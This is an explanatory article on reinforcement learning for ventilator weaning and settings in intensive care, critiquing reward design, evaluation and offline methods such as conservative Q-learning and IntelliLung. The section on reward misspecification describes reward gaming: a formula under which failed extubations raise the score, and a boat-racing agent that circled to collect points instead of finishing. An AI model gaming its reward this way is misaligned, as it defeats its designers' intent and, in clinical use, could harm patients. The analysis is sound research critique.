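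The algorithm estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward if the patient is in state s, receives action a now and receives the best available action at every later step. It starts with Q₀ = 0 everywhere. In round k it computes a new target for each recorded step:

Qₖ(s, a) ← r + γ · max Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here Qₖ₋₁ is the estimate from the previous round, and the maximum runs over all eight actions a′ that could come next. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 20, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The algorithm then fits a regression model to the targets, so that it can also estimate Q for states that do not appear in the records. If the best-looking next action is one that clinicians rarely took, its value is largely a guess. After the last round K, the policy recommends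 the action with the highest Q in each state:

π(s) = the action a with the largest Q_K(s, a)

For the regression, the group compared a set of 50 randomised decision trees with a neural network, which ran about four times faster. Both converged after about 60 of the 100 rounds. The group then trained another 100 trees to reproduce the recommended actions, so that clinicians could see which features mattered most. These were arterial oxygen pressure, pH, inspired oxygen, oxygen flow and PEEP, which the group took as a sign that the policy resembled normal practice.

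The number of rounds matters for safety because each round extends the period Q covers by ten minutes. After 100 rounds, Q covers 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours. Clinicians usually measure extubation failure over 48 or 72 hours. In an exact calculation, a reintubation more than 17 hours after extubation could not lower the value of extubating now. The trees make this limit less strict, since they give similar states similar values and can spread a penalty back faster than one step per round. But if the estimates hardly changed after 60 rounds, rewards more than ten hours away probably had little effect.

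### Agreement with clinicians

Both versions of the policy matched clinicians' ventilator decisions in roughly 85% of steps. For sedation, the tree-based version matched in 58% of steps and the neural one in 28%, barely better than picking one of the four levels at random. Prasad and colleagues suspected that the network had fitted the training patients too closely, and continued with the tree-based version. The 85% figure has become the study's best-known result. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, still reports it as the algorithm's achievement.

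The figure means little on its own. With 1.5 million steps over 1,800 admissions, an average stay has about 830 steps, or nearly six days. A patient with one intubation and one extubation changes ventilator status twice. A rule that always kept the current status would match the clinicians in 828 of 830 steps, or 99.8%, and would never recommend an extubation. If patients spent 85% of their steps on the ventilator, a rule that always chose ventilation would score 85%. Prasad and colleagues do not report the share of steps spent on the ventilator.

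Agreement of 85% is low compared with the do-nothing rule. The policy's choices differed from the clinicians' in about 125 steps of an average stay, or 21 hours. The percentage doesn't show whether the patients could have been off the ventilator during those hours, as the tool is meant to detect, or whether the policy would have removed the tube from people who still needed it.

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* to a later weaning policy that agreed with clinicians over 99% of the time. They find this unsurprising because there are only two ventilator actions and changes are rare, and they ask for precision and recall instead. For extubation, recall would be the share of clinicians' extubations that the policy also recommended at about that time. Precision would be the share of the policy's recommended extubations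 that clinicians carried out. Recall would expose the do-nothing rule, which would score zero. But both measures would still only show how closely a policy matches clinicians, and the project began from the view that clinicians wait too long.

The 58% figure for sedation calls for the same caution. Choosing randomly among the four levels would score 25%, but always choosing the most common level would score at least that and perhaps far more. It is hard to judge how good 58% is without knowing how often each level occurred.

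Prasad and colleagues also compared outcomes by sorting the 664 test admissions into six groups according to how often the tree-based policy differed from the care the patient received. Patients whose care matched the policy completely had no reintubations, and the average number rose as the differences grew, with up to seven intubations in the group that differed most. They concluded that the policy on average outperformed clinical practice on reintubation and on keeping vital signs in range. This doesn't follow, because sicker patients may be both more likely to receive care that differs from the policy and more likely to need reintubation. Rewards were also higher where care matched the policy, but the reward includes the reintubation penalty, so this is partly the same finding.

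### How the weights decide when to extubate

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are considerably sensitive to the relative weights in the reward. The earlier example of the man with pneumonia shows why. Suppose his 20% risk of extubation failure falls to 12% if staff wait 12 hours. Let c be the penalty the designers assign to an hour on the ventilator, and R the penalty for a reintubation. Extubating now scores −0.20R and waiting scores −12c − 0.12R, so the policy extubates now whenever R is below 150c. The designers therefore have to decide whether a reintubation is worse than 150 extra hours on the ventilator, a little over six days. If they think it is as bad as four days (R = 96c), the policy extubates him now, and if they think it is as bad as eight days (R = 192c), the policy waits. Both opinions are defensible, and doctors could debate them much more easily in this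 form than as values of C3 and C7.

The actual formula can also reward a failed extubation. Taking a patient off the ventilator adds C3, and putting the patient back on subtracts C7. Leaving aside the smaller terms for vital signs, oxygenation and the steps in between, a failed extubation changes the total by C3 − C7. If the designers set C3 at 10 and C7 at 4, each failure adds 6 points. An extubation with probability p of failing adds C3 − pC7 on average. When C3 is larger than C7, this is positive even for p = 1, so extubating a patient who is certain to fail still raises the total. Discounting makes this worse because the penalty comes later than the bonus.

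Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward misspecification, which means that the score goes up without the program doing what its designers wanted. Riachi and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game instead learned to circle one spot on the track, where it could hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

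There is a known way to add intermediate rewards without creating such loops. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus does not change which policy is best if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be 5 off the ventilator and 0 on it. Extubation then adds 5 and reintubation subtracts 5, so a round trip gains nothing. The weaning reward does not have this form, since nothing ties C3 to C7. Prasad and colleagues name this kind of invariance as something to achieve before clinical use. But the theorem only protects an underlying reward that is already right, and someone still has to decide how bad a reintubation is.

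Later experiments show that the problem persists. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) based its reward partly on the 2017 formula. Its policies set the inspired oxygen and the ventilator's breathing rate for simulated patients, whose responses come from real records of similar patients. Success meant meeting extubation criteria for six hours in a row. When Chang and Kuo raised the final reward for success from 10 to 100, and the penalty for failure to match, several algorithms reached the criteria sooner. But those algorithms also chose more actions that no clinician had taken with similar patients, and fewer simulated patients met the criteria.

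With the standard reward, the best policies met the criteria in 95% of severely ill simulated patients, compared with 39% for a "physician policy". The physician policy samples actions according to their frequency in the records, so it is a poor substitute for a real doctor. One criterion is an inspired oxygen fraction of at most 0.5, which a policy can meet by turning the oxygen down, provided the patient's oxygen saturation stays adequate. The simulation ends when the criteria are met, so it never includes extubation or reintubation.

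### Deaths, withdrawn treatment and unknown readiness

Prasad and colleagues left out patients who died. They argue that most of these deaths had causes other than weaning, and that a better weaning policy would probably not have prevented them. This must be true for many patients, since changing the extubation time would not save a man dying of septic shock. Prasad and colleagues instead define failure as prolonged ventilation, unsuccessful breathing trials or reintubation.

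But some patients die after a failed extubation, as nearly 30% of the reintubated patients in WEAN SAFE did. Even if the failure caused only some of those deaths, removing them all makes extubation look safer than it was. Suppose staff extubate 1,000 patients like the man with pneumonia today. With a 20% risk, 200 fail, and if 30% of those die, 60 patients disappear from the records. The remaining 940 include 140 failures, so the apparent risk is 14.9%. If staff wait 12 hours, 120 fail and 36 of them die, which leaves 84 failures among 964 patients, or 8.7%. (To keep the sum simple, nobody else dies.)

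The apparent benefit of waiting has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 6.2. In the earlier example, the policy now extubates at once whenever R is below about 194c instead of 150c. Even a designer who carefully chose R = 170c would get a policy that extubates the man now, whereas the same choice with complete records would have kept him on the ventilator. The exclusion also depends on whether a patient leaves hospital alive, which clinicians do not know while he is on the ventilator. The tool would therefore give advice about the kind of patients that its designers had removed from training.

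Putting the deaths back into the data would cause a different problem, because some extubations are not attempts at weaning. The patient, the family and the doctors have agreed to stop life support, and staff remove the tube so that the patient can die in comfort. In a table of ventilator times, this looks like a success because the ventilator goes from on to off and nobody puts the tube back. The 2017 reward would add C3 for the extubation and C4 for each step until the patient died. It would never subtract C7, and it has no term for death. An algorithm that learned from these stays could overestimate how well extubation works for very ill patients.

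Excluding deaths removes most such cases, though Prasad and colleagues do not give this as a reason. A patient discharged alive to hospice care might still be included, depending on how the filter treats such discharges. Chang and Kuo instead excluded patients with orders not to resuscitate or intubate. This is more direct, but it also removes patients with such orders whom staff were weaning in the ordinary way. It would be better to keep the deaths, mark the stays in which treatment goals changed, and give death its own term in the reward. Someone would have to read the notes to mark those stays reliably.

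The records also lack some facts about living patients. Prasad and colleagues point out that a patient may be too weak to protect his airway, and that intensive care charts do not record this directly. If two men have identical values for all 32 features, but one has a strong cough and the other cannot clear his throat, the policy has to give both the same recommendation. Its risk estimate averages over such patients, so it is too high for the first man and too low for the second. Records of more patients with the same 32 features would make the average more precise but would not help the policy tell the two men apart.

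The records also don't show exactly when a patient became ready for extubation. They only put bounds on that time, a problem statisticians call censoring. If staff successfully extubate a patient at 3 p.m. on Thursday, he was ready by then, but he may have been ready on Wednesday morning. Prasad and colleagues write this as t_e ≤ t, where t is the time of the extubation and t_e is the true time of readiness. A failed breathing trial shows that the attempt was too early, but not by how much.

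The designers want to reduce unnecessary hours on the ventilator, but the database doesn't record which hours were unnecessary. The reward can therefore only penalize time on the ventilator, and it penalizes an hour the patient needed as much as one he didn't. The group considers correcting for the timing of clinicians' decisions crucial to a fair evaluation, especially where the policy and the clinicians disagree.

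### Inferring the reward from clinicians' behaviour

Designers who cannot justify their weights might try to infer the ones clinicians already use. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward under which the clinicians' recorded decisions would be the best ones. Prasad and colleagues suggested it as the next step, and Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) carried it out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*. They used the same database, exclusions and seven-weight formula as Prasad and colleagues, but with 13 features instead of 32. Their data came from 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol.

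Their first method, apprenticeship learning, compares how much time a policy and the clinicians spend in various conditions, but it did not converge. Yu and colleagues blame the features it compared. A patient's length of stay and number of intubations depend on factors such as bed shortages or a doctor's personal style, so they do not separate expert decisions from others. The researchers then used a Bayesian method, which assumes that clinicians choose an action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under a candidate set of weights and α measures how consistently clinicians pick the best action. The method tries many sets of weights and favours those that make the recorded decisions probable.

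The policy from the inferred weights agreed with clinicians on ventilation in 99.7% of test steps, and one with seven equal weights in 99.6%. Three policies with random weights did far worse. The weights for staying off and staying on the ventilator suggest why:

| Weights | C4 (staying off) | C6 (staying on) | Agreement on ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% |
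| Random, first set | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% |
| Random, second set | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% |
| Random, third set | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% |

Yu and colleagues interpret C6 as the cost of each further hour on the ventilator, and conclude from its high value that doctors care a great deal about that cost. But their formula has a plus sign in front of C6, and they kept all weights between 0 and 1, so as printed, C6 is a bonus for staying on the ventilator. Agreement is almost perfect where this bonus is at least as large as the one for staying off, and drops sharply where it is smaller. We would expect this pattern if nearly all test steps came from ventilated patients and the two successful policies recommended the ventilator every time. Yu and colleagues do not report how many steps were ventilated, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. Riachi and colleagues offer another explanation,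 that random weights may penalise ventilator time or failed extubation too heavily.

The sign of C6 reverses the clinical meaning of the inferred weights. If C6 is treated as a penalty and vital signs are left aside, the weights favour extubating almost anyone, since a step on the ventilator loses 0.28 and a step off it loses at most 0.12, even when the patient fails all three oxygenation criteria. If C6 is treated as printed, the weights favour leaving the tube in. Under either reading, C3 (0.18) is nine times C7 (0.02), so a failed extubation gains more reward from removing the tube than it loses from reintubation.

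Even if the sign were not in doubt, agreement could not show that the method had found what clinicians want. The equal and inferred weights differ widely but produce almost the same agreement, both on sedation (53.9% and 54.2%) and on ventilation. Riachi and colleagues explain that the problem is ill-posed because many different rewards can make the same behaviour look best. They suggest that the terms overlap, since a failed extubation upsets the vital signs and also leads to more hours on the ventilator. The most important features also differ between studies. Age, heart rate and breathing rate ranked highest for Yu and colleagues, while the 2017 policies relied mainly on blood gases and oxygen settings, and each group considered its own list clinically sensible.

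A policy learned from clinicians in order to improve on them can resemble the care of patients who did badly more than the care of those who did well. Yu and colleagues divided their test patients into an "expert" group, with one intubation and successful breathing trials, and others whose trials failed or who were intubated more than once. The inferred policy matched the sedation decisions in 44.5% of steps for the expert group and 63.4% for patients with several intubations. The labels are doubtful, however, because a patient can need a second intubation after excellent care.

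Riachi and colleagues note that keeping only the stays that ended well would not solve this, because the remaining patients would be less severely ill. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) filtered intensive care data more selectively, though not for weaning. They inferred a reward, removed the stays in which decisions differed sharply from the consensus of other clinicians, and inferred the reward again. The benefit varied by disease, and the effects differed between demographic groups. For weaning, the method could easily remove the wrong stays, because if most clinicians wait too long to extubate, a doctor who extubates at the right time departs from the consensus.

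Another option is to train the policy to imitate clinicians directly. *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020) added a term to the training objective that penalises differences from the recorded decisions. Agreement on ventilation was 99.48% without the term and 99.55% with it, both slightly below what the do-nothing rule would score on a typical stay in the 2017 data. Agreement on sedation was 41.5% either way, although the doses were closer to the clinicians' on average with the term.

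Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) used a more cautious method in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*. They started with reward weights proposed by the designer and changed them as little as possible until the resulting policy met two conditions. Its estimated value had to be within a set distance of the value of the clinicians' policy, and the records had to contain enough similar decisions to evaluate it. They also replaced the seven weights with three penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The data covered 6,883 admissions in hourly steps, again only of patients who were successfully discharged.

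The new reintubation penalty removes the delay in the 2017 formula. The designers know from the records which patients later needed the tube again, so they can apply the penalty from the first hour after extubation. But it applies to every hour off the ventilator before the reintubation. With their discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the total penalty is 1.9 for a patient reintubated after two hours and about 9.9 for one reintubated after 40 hours. There is no obvious clinical reason why the later failure should count five times as much.

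A designer who penalises only ventilator time gets a policy that the records can hardly evaluate. To measure this, Prasad and colleagues computed an effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

where ρ is the weight of each patient's stay, which is large if the new policy would have been much more likely than the clinicians to choose the recorded actions. If all stays have equal weight, N_eff is simply their number, and if one stay dominates, it falls towards 1. For the policy that penalised only ventilator time, it was 2.0. An estimate of how that policy would perform would rest on the equivalent of two patients, from a test set of 3,883 admissions. After the method had added small penalties for reintubation and abnormal vital signs, N_eff rose to 13.3, which is still very few. It was highest, at 119.1, for a policy that mostly penalised abnormal vital signs off the ventilator.

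The weights that met both conditions clustered around that last penalty and so favoured keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a bias in the clinicians' behaviour. Starting close to current practice is reasonable for safety, because the resulting policy is unlikely to recommend anything drastic. But the aim in 2017 was to correct clinicians' tendency to wait too long, and these conditions favour policies that repeat it.

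## IntelliLung and the danger of actions the records do not cover

The systems in this section choose ventilator settings such as inspired oxygen and PEEP, not when to extubate. They are relevant to weaning because it begins with gradually lowering support. The 2017 weaning policy had eight actions, but a system that sets five or six controls at once has thousands, and clinicians have rarely or never used most of those combinations. The system therefore has to estimate their outcomes from little or no data, and the usual learning method tends to pick combinations whose estimates are too optimistic.

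### Why rare actions look better than they are

Even for small problems, records cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. Chang and Kuo described each simulated patient by age, sex, three vital signs and two ventilator settings over about three hours. They estimate that this allows 5 × 10¹³ different observations, but they had only 368,169 recorded examples to learn from. For the rest, an algorithm has to extrapolate from similar patients and actions.

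The Q-function update uses the highest estimate among the possible next actions, which works only if the estimates are accurate. Suppose the man with pneumonia is on pressure support of 14 cmH2O, and the algorithm compares four settings for the next hour. All the numbers are invented, and the last column relates to the remedy described below.

| Pressure support (cmH2O) | Share of similar cases | True value | Estimated value | Estimate with penalty |
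|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 43% | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.0 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The estimates are nearly right for the two common settings but badly wrong for the two rare ones, 5 and 20. The estimate for 20 is too low, which does no harm because 20 is not the best setting anyway. The estimate for 5 is so high that the policy chooses it and cuts the man's support from 14 to 5 in one step. This can happen even when the estimates are not too high on average, because choosing the setting with the highest estimate favors those that are too high.

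The error then spreads to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated value of the previous step is 0.9 × (13.0 − 11.0) = 1.8 too high, and the estimate for the step before that is 1.62 too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, explains why this is worse than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program can try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so longer training does not correct the error.

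The decisions in the records differ from those the new policy would make, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. Once the policy is in use, patients' conditions will also differ from those in the records. If a policy lowers support faster than the doctors in the records did, some patients will be on low support on their second day of severe pneumonia, and the records may include hardly any patients like them.

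### A penalty for unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning makes the algorithm pessimistic about actions that clinicians seldom took. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training objective, so that the algorithm minimises

α × (average Q of the actions it favours − average Q of the actions clinicians took) + ½ × (average squared error)

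The squared error is the gap between each estimate and its update target. The new term pushes down the values of actions the algorithm currently rates highly and pushes up those of recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of the push. If every state had its own separate estimates, the minimum would be

Q(a) = target(a) − α × (μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

where b(a) is the share of similar cases in which clinicians chose action a. The other share, μ(a), is the weight the algorithm gives to the action, and in the main version of the method it is proportional to e^Q(a). In the table, α is 0.1 and the algorithm ends up giving a pressure of 5 a weight of 28%, against 1% in the records. The penalty is 0.1 × (28 − 1) = 2.7, which brings the estimate down from 13.0 to 10.3. The estimate for 12 hardly moves, because the two shares are similar, and the policy now recommends 12.

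Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy is very probably no higher than its true value. More data allow a smaller α. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, not to each action separately, and the proof assumes that clinicians took every action at least occasionally. It offers no protection if the designers specified the wrong reward, or if doctors chose a setting for reasons missing from the records.

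The penalty lowers the estimated value of rare actions whether they are good or bad. Suppose a pressure of 5 were the best setting for this man, with a value of 11.5, and the algorithm had estimated it correctly. The same penalty would reduce the estimate to about 9.8, and the policy would still recommend a pressure of 12. If clinicians lower support too slowly, faster weaning will be rare in the records, so the penalty will count against it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that staying close to existing practice can miss a large improvement when a much better policy exists.

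*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the choice of actions more directly. A second model proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the policy chooses mainly among those. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* instead attaches a measure of uncertainty to the Q-values of ventilator settings. Both methods depend on the same records, so neither can show whether an untried setting would have worked.

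### IntelliLung and its six settings

IntelliLung is an EU-funded project to build decision support for ventilated patients. According to CORDIS's *AI-driven lung support decisions*, the project also covers machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Yousuf, Li and colleagues describe the learning method in a March 2026 paper, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*. The detailed figures below are from the version they posted in June 2025 and later revised for publication.

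The IntelliLung group combined MIMIC-IV with eICU, which covers many American hospitals, and the European database HiRID. The combined data covered 12,572 adults ventilated for at least four hours, with about 1.25 million hours of ventilation in one-hour steps. Only 1,538 of the patients came from MIMIC-IV, where Chang and Kuo had found 10,633 usable stays. The IntelliLung group excluded patients who had no readings for one or more required variables, which probably explains much of the difference. Doctors order fewer blood tests for patients who are doing well, so this filter may have removed many patients who were easy to wean.

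The system recommends a ventilation mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, PEEP, inspired oxygen and driving pressure (the pressure above PEEP that pushes each breath in). The mode has two options, and the other five settings are numbers on a scale. According to Yousuf and colleagues, earlier studies handled only two or three settings because they divided each scale into bins, and each added setting multiplied the number of combinations. With the bins that IntelliLung's clinicians drew up, the six settings would give 2 × 7 × 9 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 21,168 combinations if they were independent.

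FactoredCQL, a version of the system that uses the conservative penalty, keeps the bins but allows only combinations of settings that occur somewhere in the records. It also scores each setting separately and adds up the scores, so it has far fewer values to learn. But a combination is allowed if any clinician used it with any patient, even one quite unlike the man with pneumonia. Adding separate scores also ignores how settings interact. Lowering his PEEP or his oxygen alone may be safe, but lowering both in the same hour could leave him short of oxygen.

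Bins create a further problem when a recommendation has to be converted into exact settings. A clinician who wants a PEEP in the 4 to 8 range usually picks one of a few familiar values. A program that uses the bin's average or a random point in it can choose a value that nobody uses, and it does this for five settings at once. The group measured the effect with a coverage score, the average log-likelihood of a policy's choices under a model fitted to the records. Higher scores mean choices more like the clinicians'. A policy that produced exact numbers scored −0.38. When the group binned the same policy's choices and converted them back, the score fell to −36 with each bin's most common value, −619 with the average and −2,453 with a random point.

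Coverage is a poor measure of danger, even when the differences look this large. If clinicians nearly always choose whole numbers, a PEEP of 6.3 is improbable under the model, but it is unlikely to harm a patient who does well at 6. An oxygen setting that is 20 points too low for one patient may be common for others. The coverage score is more useful as a warning that the value estimates may be unreliable. Several of them became far too high or failed to converge when the group tried to evaluate the converted settings.

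The group avoided bins by adapting two existing algorithms to choose the mode from a list and the other settings as exact numbers. HybridIQL learns values only from actions that clinicians took, so it never estimates the value of an untried setting. It then trains a policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected. HybridEDAC considers untried settings, but it trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. The training encourages these estimates to differ, so that an unfamiliar action should get at least one low value.

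| Policy | Coverage | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not reported | −8.83 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |

All three policies have higher estimated values than the clinicians' policy, but the estimates rise as the policies move away from the records. This could be real improvement, since a better policy would have to differ from current practice, but overestimating the value of rare actions would produce the same pattern. The group warns that its evaluation method can overestimate policies that differ greatly from the records, and thinks clinicians are more likely to adopt HybridIQL.

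The choice of which trained policy to report can add to the optimism. For each algorithm, the group saved many versions during training, kept the 10% with the best coverage, and chose the one with the highest estimated value, which is again a maximum over uncertain estimates. The coverage filter limits the problem, but it only compares versions of the same algorithm, and the best 10% for HybridEDAC still chose actions far from those in the records.

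The group also shows that checking whether a policy uses the same range of settings as doctors is not enough, because the policy can still give those settings to the wrong patients. Across all patients, the policies' tidal volumes were distributed much like the clinicians'. When the group accounted for which patient received which volume, coverage was −11.8 for HybridIQL and −167.8 for HybridEDAC. Even HybridIQL can recommend something unsafe if clinicians did it in the records, and the group plans to add limits from ventilation guidelines.

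IntelliLung has since moved to an observational study in patients. Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists a target of 530 patients and a schedule from May 2025 to December 2027. The main outcome, according to another copy at Syfrah (2024), is the share of running time in which the staff's settings match the system's. High agreement would show that the advice resembles current care, while low agreement could mean that the advice is either bad or better than current care. TU Dresden (2024), which coordinates the project, reports that in earlier proof-of-concept work the algorithm often chose lower oxygen and PEEP than conventional ventilation. Such reductions are steps toward weaning, but measuring agreement cannot show whether they are better or worse for patients than the settings staff chose.

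### What a reward based on ventilator-free days hides

IntelliLung's main reward is ventilator-free days, which it calculates from the time on the ventilator and the times of any reintubation or death. A second reward is given for keeping physiological measurements in safe ranges. The group compared ventilator-free days with a reward of 100 points for survival and −100 for death. A stay's estimated value had almost no correlation with how well the patient stayed in range when the survival reward was added to the safe-range reward (0.04), compared with a correlation of 0.37 when ventilator-free days were used. The reward for survival or death was so large and came so late that it outweighed the hourly rewards, and much of what causes death has nothing to do with the ventilator.

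Ventilator-free days avoid that, but they also let shorter ventilation compensate for deaths. Take two invented policies, each applied to 100 patients, with death scored as zero:

- Under the first, 20 patients die and the survivors average 20.0 ventilator-free days, so the overall average is 16.0.
- Under the second, 25 die and the survivors average 21.5 days, so the overall average is 16.1.

The algorithm chooses the second policy, in which five more people die and the survivors leave the ventilator a day and a half sooner. In this example, a death lowers the score by 20 points, as much as one extra day on the ventilator for each of 20 survivors. Few doctors would accept that exchange if asked directly. A learning algorithm receives only the total score, whereas the ACTiVE trial, which also used ventilator-free days, reported deaths separately so that readers could see whether the two moved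 together.

If the reward comes only at the end of a stay, discounting makes it small in the first days. With the factor of 0.99 per hour that the group used for FactoredCQL, a reward ten days away is discounted to 9% of its full value. The group therefore gives the ventilator-free-days reward at every step. It acknowledges that repeated rewards normally favour longer stays, but argues that this one does not, because it shrinks to zero as the stay approaches the maximum length.

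The argument has a gap. Over a 28-day period, a patient who leaves the ventilator after five days has 23 ventilator-free days, and one who leaves after ten has 18. If each day on the ventilator earns that number, the first stay totals 5 × 23 = 115 and the second 10 × 18 = 180. Discounting at 0.99 per hour makes the totals almost equal, so only other terms in the reward could favor the shorter stay. In the group's results, longer stays did have lower estimated values (a correlation of −0.33), so the problem may not have shown up in practice, but anyone who reuses the reward should check for it.

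No single set of weights will suit every patient. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, argue that a fixed combination of survival and length of stay produces rigid policies. They compare methods that learn a range of policies with different trade-offs, so a user can choose one later. Yousuf and colleagues also use multi-objective optimisation, but they use it to select one reward before training, so the clinician still gets only one trade-off.

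### From VentAI and DeepVent to digital twins

IntelliLung had two well-known predecessors, both trained on MIMIC-III. VentAI (Peine and colleagues, 2021) grouped patients into a fixed set of states and used Q-learning to adjust settings including PEEP and inspired oxygen. DeepVent, presented in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022), replaced the fixed states with a neural network and added the conservative penalty. Its training rewarded survival to 90 days, with smaller rewards along the way for improving vital signs. Both research teams estimated from old records that their systems would get better results than the doctors in the database.

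Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Warwick also tested such a policy on simulated patients, in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They are a different team from the one that inferred rewards in 2019. Their policy, T-CQL, combines the conservative penalty with a transformer, a neural network that reads sequences, so it can use the patient's recent course as well as the latest readings. They trained it on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation divided into two-hour steps. The policy sets five controls, which gives 13,440 possible combinations of settings.

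The final reward is +1 if the patient survives 90 days and −1 if not. At each earlier step, the policy receives half the fall in the APACHE-II score, a measure of how ill the patient is, plus half the fall in driving pressure, each divided by its maximum in the data. If driving pressure drops from 15 to 12 cmH2O and the maximum is 40, the pressure part of the reward is 0.5 × 3/40, or about 0.04. A later rise in pressure subtracts from the reward, so the policy cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly raising and lowering it. The reward does not include days on the ventilator or reintubation. T-CQL learns gentler ventilation, which overlaps with weaning but is a different goal.

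The design leaves the current ventilator settings out of the patient's state, on the grounds that the patient's condition already reflects them. This is a concern for weaning because a normal blood oxygen level is a sign of recovery in a patient on 30% oxygen but of serious lung disease in a patient on 80%, and the policy may be unable to distinguish the two.

The other concern is the penalty, which is supposed to grow when the model is uncertain. In the training objective as printed, the uncertainty score appears only as a multiplier of the penalty. The algorithm can therefore lower the objective by making the score small everywhere, and no other term counteracts this. Unless the code prevents it, T-CQL may end up with little more than the ordinary conservative penalty.

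The Warwick group tested the finished policy in simulation on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs with properties drawn from a range calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital. A twin met the safety targets if its arterial oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, its carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg and its peak airway pressure at most 35 cmH2O. The table compares the results with the values estimated from old records. DDQN is a standard form of deep Q-learning with no penalty for unfamiliar actions, and BCQ is the batch-constrained method.

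| Policy | Estimated value from records | Safety targets met in twins | Driving pressure reduced in twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (MIMIC) | 0.46 | 43.88% | 37.76% |
| DDQN | excluded | 22.45% | 20.41% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.83% | 40.82% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.69% | 33.67% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96% | 44.90% |

DDQN shows the danger of overestimation. On unfamiliar cases its average value estimate was above 1, the highest final reward any patient can receive, and it did worst in the twins. But in Chang and Kuo's simulator, DDQN and conservative Q-learning both had 95% success. There were only two settings to choose there, and training penalized unprecedented actions, so the algorithm had fewer chances to misjudge an action.

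DeepVent looked far better than clinicians when evaluated on old records but did worse than them in the digital twins. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that evaluation from records is unreliable. It may be, but the two tests also measure different things, since the records are used to estimate a return dominated by 90-day survival and the twins are used to check gas exchange and pressure. For T-CQL, estimated mortality from the records is 16%, compared with 27% for clinicians. It is hard to believe that ventilator settings alone could lower mortality that much, given that ACTiVE found no difference in deaths when a machine controlled most of the settings.

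T-CQL's lead in the twins is also small. The percentages match 47 of 98 twins for T-CQL and 43 for the clinicians, and a different draw of 98 could easily shift the result by four. The reported margins of error cover only variation between five runs, not between draws of twins. Under every policy, more than half of the twins missed the targets. The clinicians' settings in the comparison also come from the Boston records, while the twins are modelled on German patients. Doctors in Aachen often used a PEEP of 9 to 13 cmH2O, higher than the Boston settings, but the group does not report how many twins would have met the targets under their care.

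### Training and testing on the same simulator

Testing a policy in a simulator is circular if the designers also used that simulator to build the policy. Every simulator has errors, and a policy tuned on it can come to depend on them. Suppose a simulated patient's breathing muscles never tire. A policy that cuts support very quickly would do well in training and in any number of tests in the same simulator, but it might exhaust a real patient within a day.

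The Warwick study mostly avoids this circularity. The group trained T-CQL on hospital records from Boston, then ran it without further training on twins calibrated to patients from another country. The training procedure uses only the records, although the group writes in one sentence that random variation in the twins helps the algorithm develop robust strategies, which would suggest training on them. The group does not explain how it chose the strength of the penalty or the length of the patient history. If it tried several values and kept those that worked best in the twins, some circularity would return. The simulator also comes from the same research group, and any physiology it leaves out is missing from the test for every policy. A separate team with a different simulator could check for both problems with modest effort.

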